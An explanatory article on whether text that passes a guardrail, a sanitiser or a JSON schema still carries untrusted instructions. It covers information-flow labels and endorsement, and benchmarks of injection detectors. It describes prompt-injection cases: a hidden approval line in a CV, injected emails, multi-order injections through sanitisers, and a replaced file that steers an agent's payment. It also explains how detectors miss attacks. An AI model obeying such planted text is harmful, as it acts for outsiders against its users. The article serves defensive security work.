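# Whether filtered, guardrailed or JSON-formatted content still carries untrusted instructions

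## Screening models, JSON and prompt injection

Prompt injection is a weakness of applications built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants. It occurs when text that a model reads makes it follow someone other than its developer or user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* explains that this is usually a third party who wrote a web page, review or email that the model reads while working for somebody else. If the model can only chat, the damage may be limited to a wrong answer, but if it can send email, spend money or open private files, the third party may be able to do so too.

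Many developers respond by placing a screening model in front of the main model that answers the user or takes actions with tools. The screening model may watch for attacks, block suspicious text, rewrite a document without its instructions, or reduce it to a few JSON fields. The main model then works from that output. Security specialists disagree about how much more trust the output deserves than the original document, and the answer determines which tools developers can safely give the main model.

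### Why models do not separate instructions from data

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside document are all part of the same sequence, called the prompt. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described the consequences in a December 2025 post by David C, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

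Programs use SQL to query databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a form on a website, the site pastes it into a query, and the database executes it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's value separately so that the database engine can never interpret the value as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes this protection to SQL's grammar, which lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

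David C writes in an NCSC post that inside a language model there is only ever the next token. The post gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may comply because the line arrives in the same form as the recruiter's own instructions. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security writing, a confused deputy is a privileged component that someone without its privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can fix the ordinary kind, but David C sees "a good chance" that language models will never be completely fixed. The post therefore advises developers to use ordinary code to limit what a confused model can do, instead of only trying to keep malicious content away from it. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino,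 2026) reports that the agency later gave similar advice, urging sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for AI agents.

Developers use special markers to label system instructions, user messages and tool output (text that a tool such as a browser or mail reader brings back), and AI companies train models to rank these by authority. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes this ranking, the instruction hierarchy, as a training objective and not an architectural guarantee. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) directly measured how much the labels count inside a model. They wrapped identical web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to tell which label a passage carried from the model's internal activity alone. Then they relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four open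 models, the classifier still gave "user" an average probability of 76% to 88%, and "tool" never more than 20%, because the models were going by how the text sounded.

In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the success rate rose from 2% when the injected request registered least strongly as user speech to 70% when it registered most strongly. Ye and colleagues probed models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may distinguish the labels better.

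Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved a more general limit. Suppose an observer sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two populations of representations lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Any overlap leaves some error. At the entrance to the model overlap is certain, since the word "should" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. Deeper in, where context has altered the vectors, Pant and colleagues assume overlap instead of proving it, though the measurements by Ye and colleagues make the assumption plausible.

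The formula allows the error to be small, since a distance of 0.98 would leave an error of 1%. The full proof shows that no mechanism working only inside the shared processing can guarantee that decisions, such as whether to call a tool, stay the same when an attacker merely re-encodes the same content. This limit also applies to a screening model built like the model it protects. It does not apply to a separate program that decides whether a tool call may go ahead, a design that Pant and colleagues explicitly exempt.

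These points don't establish how often attacks succeed, and that rate has changed a great deal. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), an early measurement, planted test instructions in text that models were supposed only to process. It reported that the models treated the planted instructions as data between 13.3% and 73.2% of the time. *ASIDE* (2025) raised separation scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points by changing the model's architecture, so the lack of a boundary between instructions and data is at least partly a design choice.

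By July 2026 the best commercial models were much harder to attack. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, cited a benchmark on which attackers beat Claude Opus 5 within fifteen attempts 2.0% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time. A single attempt on Sol worked in 3.1% of cases. Repeated attempts therefore improve an attacker's chances, and anyone with an email account can easily make them. Schneier still calls prevention impossible in the general case. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had similarly told users, when discussing its browser agent, that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

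### Watchdogs, guardrails and sanitisers

Product names for screening models overlap, so the models are better classified by their output. A watchdog model monitors another model's inputs and outputs and reports anything that looks suspicious. A guardrail model returns a verdict of pass or block. A sanitiser writes new text, which is either the document with its apparent instructions removed or a JSON record of the parts that matter.

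When a guardrail passes an outsider's text, the main model reads all of it in the original wording. The same is true with a watchdog that reports without stopping anything. With a sanitiser, the main model reads only what another model wrote from the original. If the sanitiser is a language model, it too lacks a boundary between instructions and data, so an outsider can try to steer what it writes. An injection that affects a second model through the first model's output is called a multi-order prompt injection. A watchdog's report can also carry one if another model reads the report. WithSecure's *Multi-Chain Prompt Injection Attacks* describes the problem in applications that pass XML or JSON from one model call to the next, where the formatting can also hide from an attacker or tester whether the attack worked.

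OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) discusses "AI firewalling", in which an intermediary classifies incoming content as malicious or regular, and reports that such systems do not usually catch fully developed attacks. One emailed attack on ChatGPT, which outside researchers reported in 2025, resembled ordinary office correspondence and worked in 50% of tests. OpenAI argues that spotting such a message is as hard as spotting a lie, and that the classifier often lacks the context it needs.

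The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, however, reported that browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without the protective software in Anthropic's products, and in none of 129 test scenarios with it. One layer scans incoming data for hidden instructions before the model processes it, and another blocks dangerous actions. The figures cover both layers together, so the scan's own contribution is unknown.

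### JSON and the support email

JSON is a plain-text format for passing records between programs. A JSON object is a set of named fields, each holding a number, a string of text, true or false, a list, or another object. A schema specifies which fields the object must have and the type of each value, and it may add limits such as a maximum length or a fixed list of choices. Structured output is model output forced to fit a schema. Developers like it because ordinary code can use it without interpreting prose. Models typically call tools this way too, by emitting a JSON object with the action's name and parameters, as David Brauchler's *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures* describes.

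A JSON schema constrains the form of data. It can limit a field to 200 characters, but almost any text within that limit will pass, including instructions. A conventional program looks up the fields it needs without interpreting the text in them, whereas a language model reads the field names, punctuation and quoted text as tokens, like the rest of its input.

Consider a shop that handles its support mail with AI. A stranger emails the shop. A guardrail model reads the email and passes it. A sanitiser turns the email into a JSON object with a category (one of eight that the shop has fixed), an order number, and a summary of up to 200 characters. The main model, which has one tool for issuing refunds and another for sending email, reads the JSON and never the email. For an ordinary complaint the object might look like this:

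```json
{
  "category": "damaged_item",
  "order_number": 48213,
  "summary": "Customer reports that the kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund."
}
```

The shop has now screened the message, dropped the stranger's wording and fixed the format. Its developer could easily miss that the main model is still dealing with the stranger, who supplied the order number, chose the facts in the summary and influenced the category. OpenAI describes a similar case, a human support agent who can give out refunds and gift cards. It expects customers to mislead the agent sometimes, so the employer protects itself with systems around the agent, such as a fixed limit on the refunds any one customer can receive.

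At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Brauchler, who leads AI security practice at the consultancy NCC Group, gave a talk titled *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*. One slide, "Pollution Flows Downstream", places attacker-controlled input alongside JSON preprocessing, user prompts and watchdog models, with the remark that trust is inherited at prompt time. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* explains that a model is only as trustworthy as its least trusted input, so if one model reads untrusted material and a second reads the first one's output, the second deserves no more trust than the first. The shop's main model should therefore have no power that the shop would refuse to give a stranger.

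The slide reports no experiment. It draws on the experience of a team that, according to Brauchler's abstract for the talk, surveyed dozens of AI applications and exploited their most common risks. NCC Group also sells such assessments. The team's experience is good evidence that developers mistake guardrails for a primary defence, but it doesn't show how often injections survive a sanitiser. A rule can be right for assigning permissions even if few do. Brauchler also doesn't treat all JSON alike. *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures* allows a whole number or a choice from a fixed list to pass from an untrusted model to a trusted one, provided that ordinary code, never another model, checks it. On that view, the shop's category is very different from its summary, even though both are in the same JSON object.

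### Free of instructions, true, or free of outside influence

Developers who call screened content "safe" may mean that it contains no instructions, that its claims are true, or that nobody outside the system could have influenced it.

Screening models mostly address instructions. A guardrail estimates whether an email contains any, and a sanitiser tries to leave them out. Both can be wrong, and lists of forbidden phrases work especially poorly because, as David C points out, an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. But whether an email contains instructions is a question about the text itself, and a better model can answer it more accurately.

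*Attacks by Content* (2025) argues that an attacker can subvert an agent without any instruction, by lying to it, leaving out details or feeding it slanted information. If the kettle arrived intact and the stranger says it was cracked, even a perfect sanitiser has nothing to remove, and the refund goes out. *Attacks by Content* proposes automated fact-checking, which would help the shop with some claims. The shop's records can confirm that order 48213 exists and included a kettle, but not that the kettle was cracked.

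Untrusted content here means any text or value that a person outside the system's circle of trust could have written or influenced. In the shop's JSON object, that includes the order number as well as the summary. Reading the content can't reliably show where it came from. A customer's email is untrusted even if it is accurate and contains no instructions, while a clerk's note may be entirely wrong without any outsider having influenced it. The system therefore has to record the origin of data and carry that record through every step. Laundering is the loss of that record when data is summarized, filtered or converted to another format. The shop's JSON object has fields for the category, order number and summary, but none for who wrote the email. When the main model reads the summary, nothing in the object distinguishes it from a note by the shop's own staff.

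## What information-flow theory says about filtered content

The rule that a model deserves only as much trust as its least trusted input is based on who can steer the model, so it applies even when the input looks clean. NCC Group gives the example of a prompt that combines a fixed string from the developer, a request from the user and public product reviews. The output deserves only as much trust as a reviewer, which for security purposes means none. If the output is a summary, it joins the conversation history, and any instruction a reviewer slipped into it will still be there when the model handles the user's next request. NCC Group therefore advises developers never to let anything such a model writes reach models that can carry out sensitive operations.

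Lynch and Harang (2025), who test and design AI security at the chipmaker NVIDIA, express the same idea in *From Prompts to Pwns* as "Once tainted, always untrusted". Taint is a mark on data showing that untrusted content may have influenced it. The attacks they demonstrated follow one pattern, in which untrusted input enters a system, a component that an attacker can manipulate parses or alters it, and the result goes to a tool. A language model used as a sanitiser is one such component. They still advise sanitising or guardrailing any untrusted source that developers can't avoid. This is consistent with the rule, because a filter can make successful attacks rarer even though its output still counts as an outsider's when developers assign permissions.

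Neither slogan explains why a filter would be unable to restore trust, or whether anything else could. Computer scientists in the field of information-flow control had studied both questions for decades before language models existed.

### Integrity labels and how they combine

Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gives a mathematical account of how to keep secrets inside a computer system. Every piece of data belongs to a security class, such as "public" or "secret". A flow relation specifies which classes may pass information to which others, and an operator gives the class of anything a program computes from two pieces of data. Information flows from one piece of data to another whenever the first affects the value of the second.

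A year later K. J. Biba applied the same structure to trustworthiness, or integrity. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting AI agents' stored memory, describes integrity as the mirror image of Denning's secrecy. The worry is that untrusted data will reach a place where it has power, rather than that secret data will reach a public place.

An integrity label is a recorded level of trust. The simplest system has two, T for trusted and U for untrusted, and combines them like this:

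T ⊔ T = T  
T ⊔ U = U  
U ⊔ U = U

The symbol ⊔ stands for the join, which combines the labels of two inputs. A result is trusted only if everything that went into it was. Systems with more levels arrange their labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join, the single most trusted label that is no more trusted than either. A label can also list everyone who might have written the data. If Ann or Bob could have written one document and Bob or Carol another, the label for a text that combines them lists Ann, Bob and Carol. The least-trusted-input rule applies the join to the labels of everything in a prompt.

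Denning requires permitted flows to be transitive. If a program may copy *a* into *b* and then *b* into *c*, the rules must also let it copy *a* directly into *c*. Otherwise, anyone could make a forbidden copy in two permitted steps. So if the rules forbid a stranger's email from flowing into a refund tool, they must also forbid it from getting there through a sanitiser. A system that lets the sanitiser read the email must forbid the sanitiser's output from reaching the tool.

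Denning also assumes that the class of a result depends only on the classes of the inputs, not on the function that combines them, so the quality of a filter doesn't affect the class of its output. She argues that this loses no generality, because a suitable set of processes can simulate an operator that does depend on the function. Separately, she requires that each input be allowed to flow into the class of the result. It would be inconsistent to allow *c* = *a* + *b* while forbidding *c* = *a*, because the sum equals *a* when *b* is zero. Similarly, a sanitiser's output for a short, innocent-looking email may be close to a copy of the email.

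### Labels inside an AI agent

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas in FIDES, a system from Microsoft. Ordinary code around the model labels data at each source (a place where data enter the system, such as an inbox) and checks the labels at each sink (a place where data have an effect, such as a payment tool). FIDES labels each of the main model's responses with the join of the labels on everything in the conversation, because nobody can reliably work out which parts the model used. A consequential tool call may go ahead only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted.

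Under that rule alone, one untrusted email would block every consequential action for the rest of the conversation. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the main model only the variables' names, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. When a task requires reading the contents, a second, quarantined model with no tools reads them, so the privileged main model can use tools without seeing untrusted text.

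In one example from Costa and colleagues, a user wants to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The quarantined model writes the summary into a variable, and the main model sends it without reading it. Nothing in the emails can affect whether a message is sent or who receives it. An email can still make the quarantined model return an empty summary. The only remedy they offer is a stricter policy that also requires trusted arguments, which would block the summary entirely.

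Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted injections. They counted 152 successful injections against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its label checks switched off, and none with them on. Separating the models was therefore not enough without the checks. The count of zero excludes three cases that AgentDojo had scored as successful injections. The kinds of case they discounted included attacks that change some text without redirecting the agent or leaking secrets, and a manipulated sanitiser might do the same.

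In May Microsoft (2026) released FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a similar experiment in GitHub's command-line coding assistant, which treats issues and files from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. Trusting private repositories assumes that everyone who can write to them is trustworthy, and the labels are only as reliable as assumptions like this one.

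### The SPA rule against laundering

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe an agent whose main model writes a complete plan from the user's request before any tool runs. An ordinary program then works through the plan, calculates the label that each value will have, and rejects the plan if any step would break a rule. For each step it computes

effective label = control label ⊔ label of input 1 ⊔ … ⊔ label of input *n*

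The control label records how much the system can trust the decisions that caused a step to run. For a tool step, the program compares the effective label with the trust level the tool requires, and a single untrusted argument makes the check fail. For a step by the quarantined model, the program skips this check, because that model has no tools to act with, and gives the output the effective label.

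Suppose the shop from the support-email example adopts SPA with a standing instruction to handle each new complaint. The control label starts as T because the instruction comes from the shop itself.

| Step in the plan | What goes in | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mail tool fetches the email | The shop's instruction (T) | U, since anyone can write to the shop |
| Quarantined model fills in the JSON object | Instruction (T) and email (U) | T ⊔ U = U |
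| Database looks up the order | Order number (U) | U, since the stranger chose which record to fetch |
| Refund tool pays the customer | Order record (U) | None: the tool requires T, so the program rejects the plan |

The second row is the rule against laundering. SPA requires the quarantined model's output to fit a schema, as the shop does, but fitting the schema doesn't change the label. Girrens and Wang give the example that a summary of an untrusted email is itself untrusted, and conclude that nobody can use the quarantined model to "launder" an attacker's content into something more trusted. Adding a guardrail before the quarantined model and a second sanitiser after it wouldn't change the table, because U ⊔ U is still U.

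If a stranger can choose which order record the shop looks up, the stranger can choose whose order the shop refunds. The lookup result in the third row therefore has to be treated as influenced by the stranger, even though the record came from the shop's own database and may be entirely accurate.

The shop can now refund nothing automatically, and Girrens and Wang measured how common that outcome is. On AgentDojo with a small OpenAI model, switching on the label checks cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because the checker rejected plans that used outside information in sensitive actions. Attack success fell from 0.4%, or four of 949 attempts, to zero. Nearly all the protection in that test came from fixing the plan before reading anything untrusted. Stopping the last four attacks mattered, but the shop would lose a lot of useful automation to do it.

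### Pass-or-block verdicts

This reasoning seems not to apply to a guardrail, because a guardrail writes no summary and its verdict comes from the shop's own software. A developer might therefore treat "pass" as a trusted value.

Denning used a one-line program to show that information about one variable can pass to another without being copied. The program sets *b* to 0 if *a* is 0. If *b* starts as 1, anyone who looks at *b* after the program finishes can tell whether *a* was zero. This is true even if *a* was 5, in which case the program never assigned anything to *b*. Denning calls this implicit flow, to distinguish it from the ordinary explicit flow, in which a program copies or computes one value from another.

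A guardrail's verdict depends on the email in the same way. The shop might, for example, send a fixed $10 voucher to the address on file whenever the guardrail passes a complaint. The amount and address are trusted, and no text from the email reaches the voucher tool, but a stranger who can write an email that passes can make the shop send a voucher. SPA handles this by joining the condition's label to the control label, so every step that depends on the verdict has a control label of T ⊔ U = U, and the voucher tool won't run. The checker treats both branches this way because an outsider can also cause a block. Someone who adds suspicious text to a genuine customer's email thread could get the customer's complaint thrown out.

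A single verdict lets the attacker choose between only two outcomes, which is one bit of influence. Costa and colleagues decided not to track implicit flows fully. Their formal guarantee, stated for secrecy, covers only explicit flows. They argue that covering implicit flows too would in effect forbid almost any publicly visible action after an agent has read something secret.

Single bits can add up, however. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, examined CaMeL, an earlier agent defence that also separates privileged and quarantined models. CaMeL tracked data carefully within each attempt at a task but did not track the loop that restarted failed attempts. Whether the security policy had blocked an attempt could reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts could reveal all of it. An outsider who sends a shop many emails, each triggering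 one yes-or-no decision, has a comparable opportunity to compromise integrity.

### Endorsement and the LLMbda calculus

Information-flow systems allow endorsement, a deliberate, rule-governed decision to raise the integrity label of a piece of data. Without it, labels could only get worse, and agents could do very little with outside information. *PerMIT* lets untrusted content drive a sensitive action only after the user confirms the exact value involved, and the confirmation applies to that value and that tool. An employee of the shop who approves a $30 refund for order 48213 would endorse only that payment, not the rest of the email.

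Garby and colleagues worked out what endorsement can and can't do in LLMbda, a small programming language for AI agents. Every value in LLMbda carries a label, every operation passes labels on, and only an explicit `endorse` instruction can raise integrity. The interpreter and the proofs about it are written in Lean, which checks each step of a proof by computer.

Their central theorem establishes a form of noninterference. Take two runs of the same program that differ only in their untrusted inputs, say an honest email in one and a malicious email in the other. Noninterference means that whatever comes out labelled as trusted is the same in both. Language models are random, so the theorem compares probability distributions instead of single results. It also tolerates one kind of influence, by letting untrusted input affect whether the program finishes. If the two runs fail to finish with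 probabilities *d*₁ and *d*₂, then

difference between the trusted results ≤ ½ × (*d*₁ + *d*₂)

where the difference is the total variation distance, the same measure that Pant and colleagues used for a model's internal representations. If both runs always finish, the trusted results have identical distributions. If each fails to finish a tenth of the time, they can differ by at most 0.1.

No program in LLMbda can obtain a trusted label by filtering alone, however good the model that does the filtering. If a sanitiser's summary depended on the email and was still labelled T (trusted), an honest and a malicious email would produce different trusted results, which the theorem rules out. To get the trusted label, the developer has to write `endorse` somewhere in the program and take responsibility for it.

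The proof also depends on developers labeling every source correctly and putting a check on every sensitive sink. Garby and colleagues treat all data sources as part of the program, and they acknowledge that a better model would cover interactions with external tools. The integrity guarantee holds only for programs that never endorse anything. Once a program does, the theorem still protects secrets but no longer limits what untrusted data can influence.

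The rule for endorsement itself is short. On the integrity side,

label after endorsement = control label ⊔ target label

Endorsing a value to T gives T ⊔ T = T if the control label is trusted, but U ⊔ T = U if it is untrusted, so in that case the value stays untrusted. An attacker who gets an agent to run code containing `endorse` therefore can't use it to make data trusted, as long as the system still tracks that the code came from untrusted data.

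This rule blocks the most natural way to turn a guardrail into an endorser, which developers would probably write as "if the guardrail passes the email, endorse the email". The guardrail has read the email, so its verdict is untrusted. The branch therefore runs under an untrusted control label, and the endorsement inside it does nothing. Garby and colleagues call it wrong to check before endorsing, even when the check is only whether a value appears on a list. Their alternative first endorses a copy of the value, while control is still trusted, then checks the copy against a fixed list and releases it only if it matches. Otherwise, the original continues with its untrusted label.

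Swapping two lines of code makes the endorsement work, but the developer then endorses the value before looking at it. They must therefore decide in advance that every value the attacker could pick from the list would be acceptable at the sink. A developer can do this for the shop's eight complaint categories, but not for every possible 200-character summary. The attacker's choice among the eight categories amounts to at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, though Garby and colleagues have not yet formally proved the general bound.

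Endorsing a value too early causes a different problem. If a program endorses the sanitiser's output and a model then writes code based on it, that code runs under trusted control, and any further endorsements in it take full effect. Garby and colleagues suggest marking each endorsed value with an extra tag and refusing to endorse it a second time.

They also tested the language by building an agent called Randori and attacking it 1,296 times on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using three models. Two attacks succeeded. In 873 runs, the attack needed a tool that the agent's plan would never have used, so the fairer figure is two out of 423. In both successes, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as it directed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent's plan endorsed those contents, as the user's request seemed to require. Removing endorsement blocked the attack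 but also reduced the number of ordinary tasks one model completed from 36 to 30 out of 48.

### Influence without harm

The argument so far concerns whether a source influenced the data, not whether that influence did any damage. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), another label-based system, defines integrity by which sources influenced a piece of data. Most people who complain about a kettle probably did receive a broken one, but their order numbers get the same U label as a fraudster's.

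Labels also overstate how much an input influences the output. If a program reads an email and always replies "Thank you for writing", an attacker can't change the reply. Denning's operator still gives the reply the email's class, because the class it assigns doesn't depend on what the program does. A real sanitiser is somewhere between this program and one that copies its input, and the label doesn't indicate where. Costa and colleagues cite work by Siddiqui and colleagues that tries to be more precise by identifying which messages influenced a model's response and regenerating the response from only those messages.

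Filtered content may be harmless, and an attacker may have no control over it, but the theory shows that filtering doesn't guarantee either. A system with that guarantee needs an endorsement somewhere. How much the missing guarantee matters depends on the sink. The shop could reasonably show an untrusted summary to an employee and still refuse to let it trigger a payment.

### What a filter would have to guarantee

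A defender of filters can reply that people are filters too. The employee who approves refunds reads a stranger's claims and sometimes believes false ones. Microsoft says that asking people to approve actions scales poorly and makes them less vigilant. If a tired employee's approval counts as an endorsement, it seems arbitrary not to count approval by a screening model that makes fewer mistakes.

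The reply is good, and nothing in LLMbda contradicts it. The `endorse` instruction raises the label of any value the developer chooses, for any reason. But the defender then needs to justify the particular filter, and "it removes instructions" is too weak a justification.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for agents, which also works for filters. An agent's decision should depend only on the task-relevant parts of the untrusted data, however an attacker manipulates the rest. The shop's sanitiser would therefore have to produce the same JSON object for any two emails that make the same claims about the same order, whatever else they contain and however persuasive their wording. Removing instructions wouldn't be enough. In one of the paper's examples, a manuscript's self-promotional language biases an AI reviewer in its favour without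 necessarily instructing the reviewer to do anything.

Even a filter that met this standard would let lies through, such as a false claim that the kettle arrived cracked. It could justify treating the summary as an accurate record of what the customer says, but not as a reason to pay. An endorsement based on the filter should therefore apply only to particular sinks, much as *PerMIT* ties each confirmation to one tool. Girrens and Wang likewise suggest that future systems could recover some of the tasks SPA rejects by using endorsements with a limited scope after an explicit check.

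Whatever their error rates, the employee and the filter also assess different things. The employee sees a specific payment to a specific customer and can judge whether it makes sense. An input guardrail classifies the email before anyone has proposed an action, so it has to be right about every use the main model might later make of the text.

The filter must also work against emails written to defeat it. If it misses 1% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 malicious emails gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attackers may do better, because they can revise an email after each refusal, and a miss rate measured on a fixed set of attacks doesn't account for those revisions.

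## Experiments on models that pass or block content

Test results for guardrail models vary greatly, even on fixed sets of attacks not adapted to the guardrail. One widely used guardrail stopped 95% of injections in one 2026 test and 2% in another, mainly because the second test used a different kind of text.

### Scores, thresholds and verdicts

A guardrail model turns a piece of text into a number. Many guardrails are classifiers that developers make by fine-tuning a small language model (training it further) on examples of attacks and harmless text. Others are prompted judges, general-purpose language models given written instructions to decide whether a text is an attack.

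Researchers can also convert a judge's answer into a number. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the judge's first word. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, asked each judge for a verdict and a confidence level. They converted the pair into one of six scores, from 0.0 for a confident "safe" to 1.0 for a confident "attack".

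The developer chooses a threshold, and ordinary code blocks any text the guardrail scores above it. A lower threshold catches more injections but also blocks more harmless text. The detection rate is the share of injections the guardrail blocks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. Any guardrail can catch every injection by blocking everything, so researchers often compare detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate.

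Developers have to set the threshold from a sample. *PVDetector* (2026) used 100 harmless queries to keep false alarms at or below 1%, but one false alarm in 100 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

The guardrail passes text that scores below the threshold unchanged. If it passes on only its verdict and not the score, later steps have no record of whether an email scored zero or just under the threshold.

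### What a pass is worth

Suppose 100 of 100,000 incoming emails carry injections, and the guardrail catches 90% of the injections and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless emails. These numbers are illustrative.

| | With an injection | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Passed | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Before screening, an email had a 0.1% chance of carrying an injection. A passed email has a chance of 10 in 98,911, or about 0.01%. In general, if *p* is the share of items with injections, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

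chance of an injection after a pass = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The tenfold reduction is valuable, but most of the blocked emails came from customers who had done nothing wrong. Only 90 of the 1,089, about 8%, contained an injection.

All 98,911 passed emails are still untrusted under the labelling rules described earlier, because a pass changes the probability that an email contains an attack but not who wrote it. The 0.01% is an average over the emails in this example. An attacker who finds a wording that passes can keep using it, so the average doesn't apply to that attacker's next email.

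### Detectors tested on tool output

The example assumes a detection rate of 90% with 1% false alarms. Liu tested whether real detectors achieve similar rates inside an agent, where they mostly screen serialised tool output. Serialised output is data that a program has written out as text, in JSON or a similar format called YAML.

Liu took the correct sequence of tool calls for each task in AgentDojo, the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used for FIDES, and in τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline. Running these calls without a language model produced 339 and 1,533 outputs, respectively, that certainly contained no injection. Liu then planted published attacks in the data, ran the calls again, and counted an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Liu tested fifteen detectors on these outputs and on a third benchmark, BIPIA, which plants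 injections in emails, tables and programming answers.

The table gives six of the fifteen. The first three columns of figures are detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the last is the false-alarm rate on clean AgentDojo outputs at each detector's default threshold.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
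| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% |

A developer who chose a detector by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which misses 98% of the injections in AgentDojo's data. At that rate, a pass from PIGuard in the email example would lower the chance of an injection only from 0.1% to 0.099%. Horizon-Labs detects close to the assumed 90% of injections on both agent benchmarks, so good detection of ordinary attacks is possible. However, Liu set each 1% threshold on the same harmless outputs used in the test, which favours every detector.

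PIGuard's training data explains much of its performance. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in it. None of the attacks behind the 95.1% score were among them, but they came from the same generator as attacks that were, and BIPIA inserts both into the same kinds of document. Liu also planted 62 attacks in τ-bench outputs. PIGuard's training data included 53 of them, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of outputs containing those 53 and 55.8% of outputs containing the other nine, so training on an attack's wording didn't help once the text around it had changed. Horizon-Labs, by contrast, trained on injections inside documents and tool responses. Liu found no exact overlap between its training data and any of the benchmarks, though the search could have missed paraphrased copies.

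False alarm rates varied just as much. PIGuard gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a routine confirmation that a password had been updated. ProtectAI v2 blocked 30.1% of clean AgentDojo outputs. Tasks average about 3.5 outputs and a single block stops a task, so 69.1% of tasks would have failed. ProtectAI v2 also blocked 66.9% of τ-bench's JSON records, but only 1.2% of ordinary emails and 0.5% of web pages.

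Format alone accounts for some of this. When Liu removed the YAML field names and gave PIGuard only the values, its false alarms on one set of AgentDojo outputs fell from 20.0% to 6.7%. Its detection rate at 1% false alarms was still only 3.0%. If the shop tested a guardrail on customers' emails and then moved it behind the sanitiser to screen JSON objects, the earlier test would be a poor guide to how often it would raise false alarms or miss attacks there.

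*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) gives another example of a misleading test. The original false-alarm rate for its detector of poisoned agent memory came from sessions in which an attack had failed. The detector raised false alarms in 39.3% of 4,360 ordinary sessions, because it was in effect flagging every agent that consulted its memory before sending an email.

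### Suspicious words and changing conditions

ProtectAI v2 is also the classifier inside LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf security toolkit. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) tested LLM Guard on several collections of prompts. On 3,986 conventional prompts, half of them attacks, LLM Guard caught 33% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, more than the models the researchers trained themselves. On 678 prompts whose harmless half contained attack-like vocabulary, it caught 0.3% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate and none at 1%.

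The researchers' own models also gave inconsistent results. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a fine-tuned classifier caught 74% of attacks in prompts like those in its training data, but between 10% and 35% in the three other collections. The best model also depended on the threshold. On the prompts with attack-like vocabulary, a simple model based on word frequencies had the best overall accuracy score, but the fine-tuned classifier caught more attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

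Akinrele and Gowda trained on only 694 prompts, and much of their data consists of requests for harmful content, which is a different problem from instructions hidden in a document. Their detection rates are therefore weak evidence about the best current guardrails. The instability is more informative because it also appears in LLM Guard, which they didn't train.

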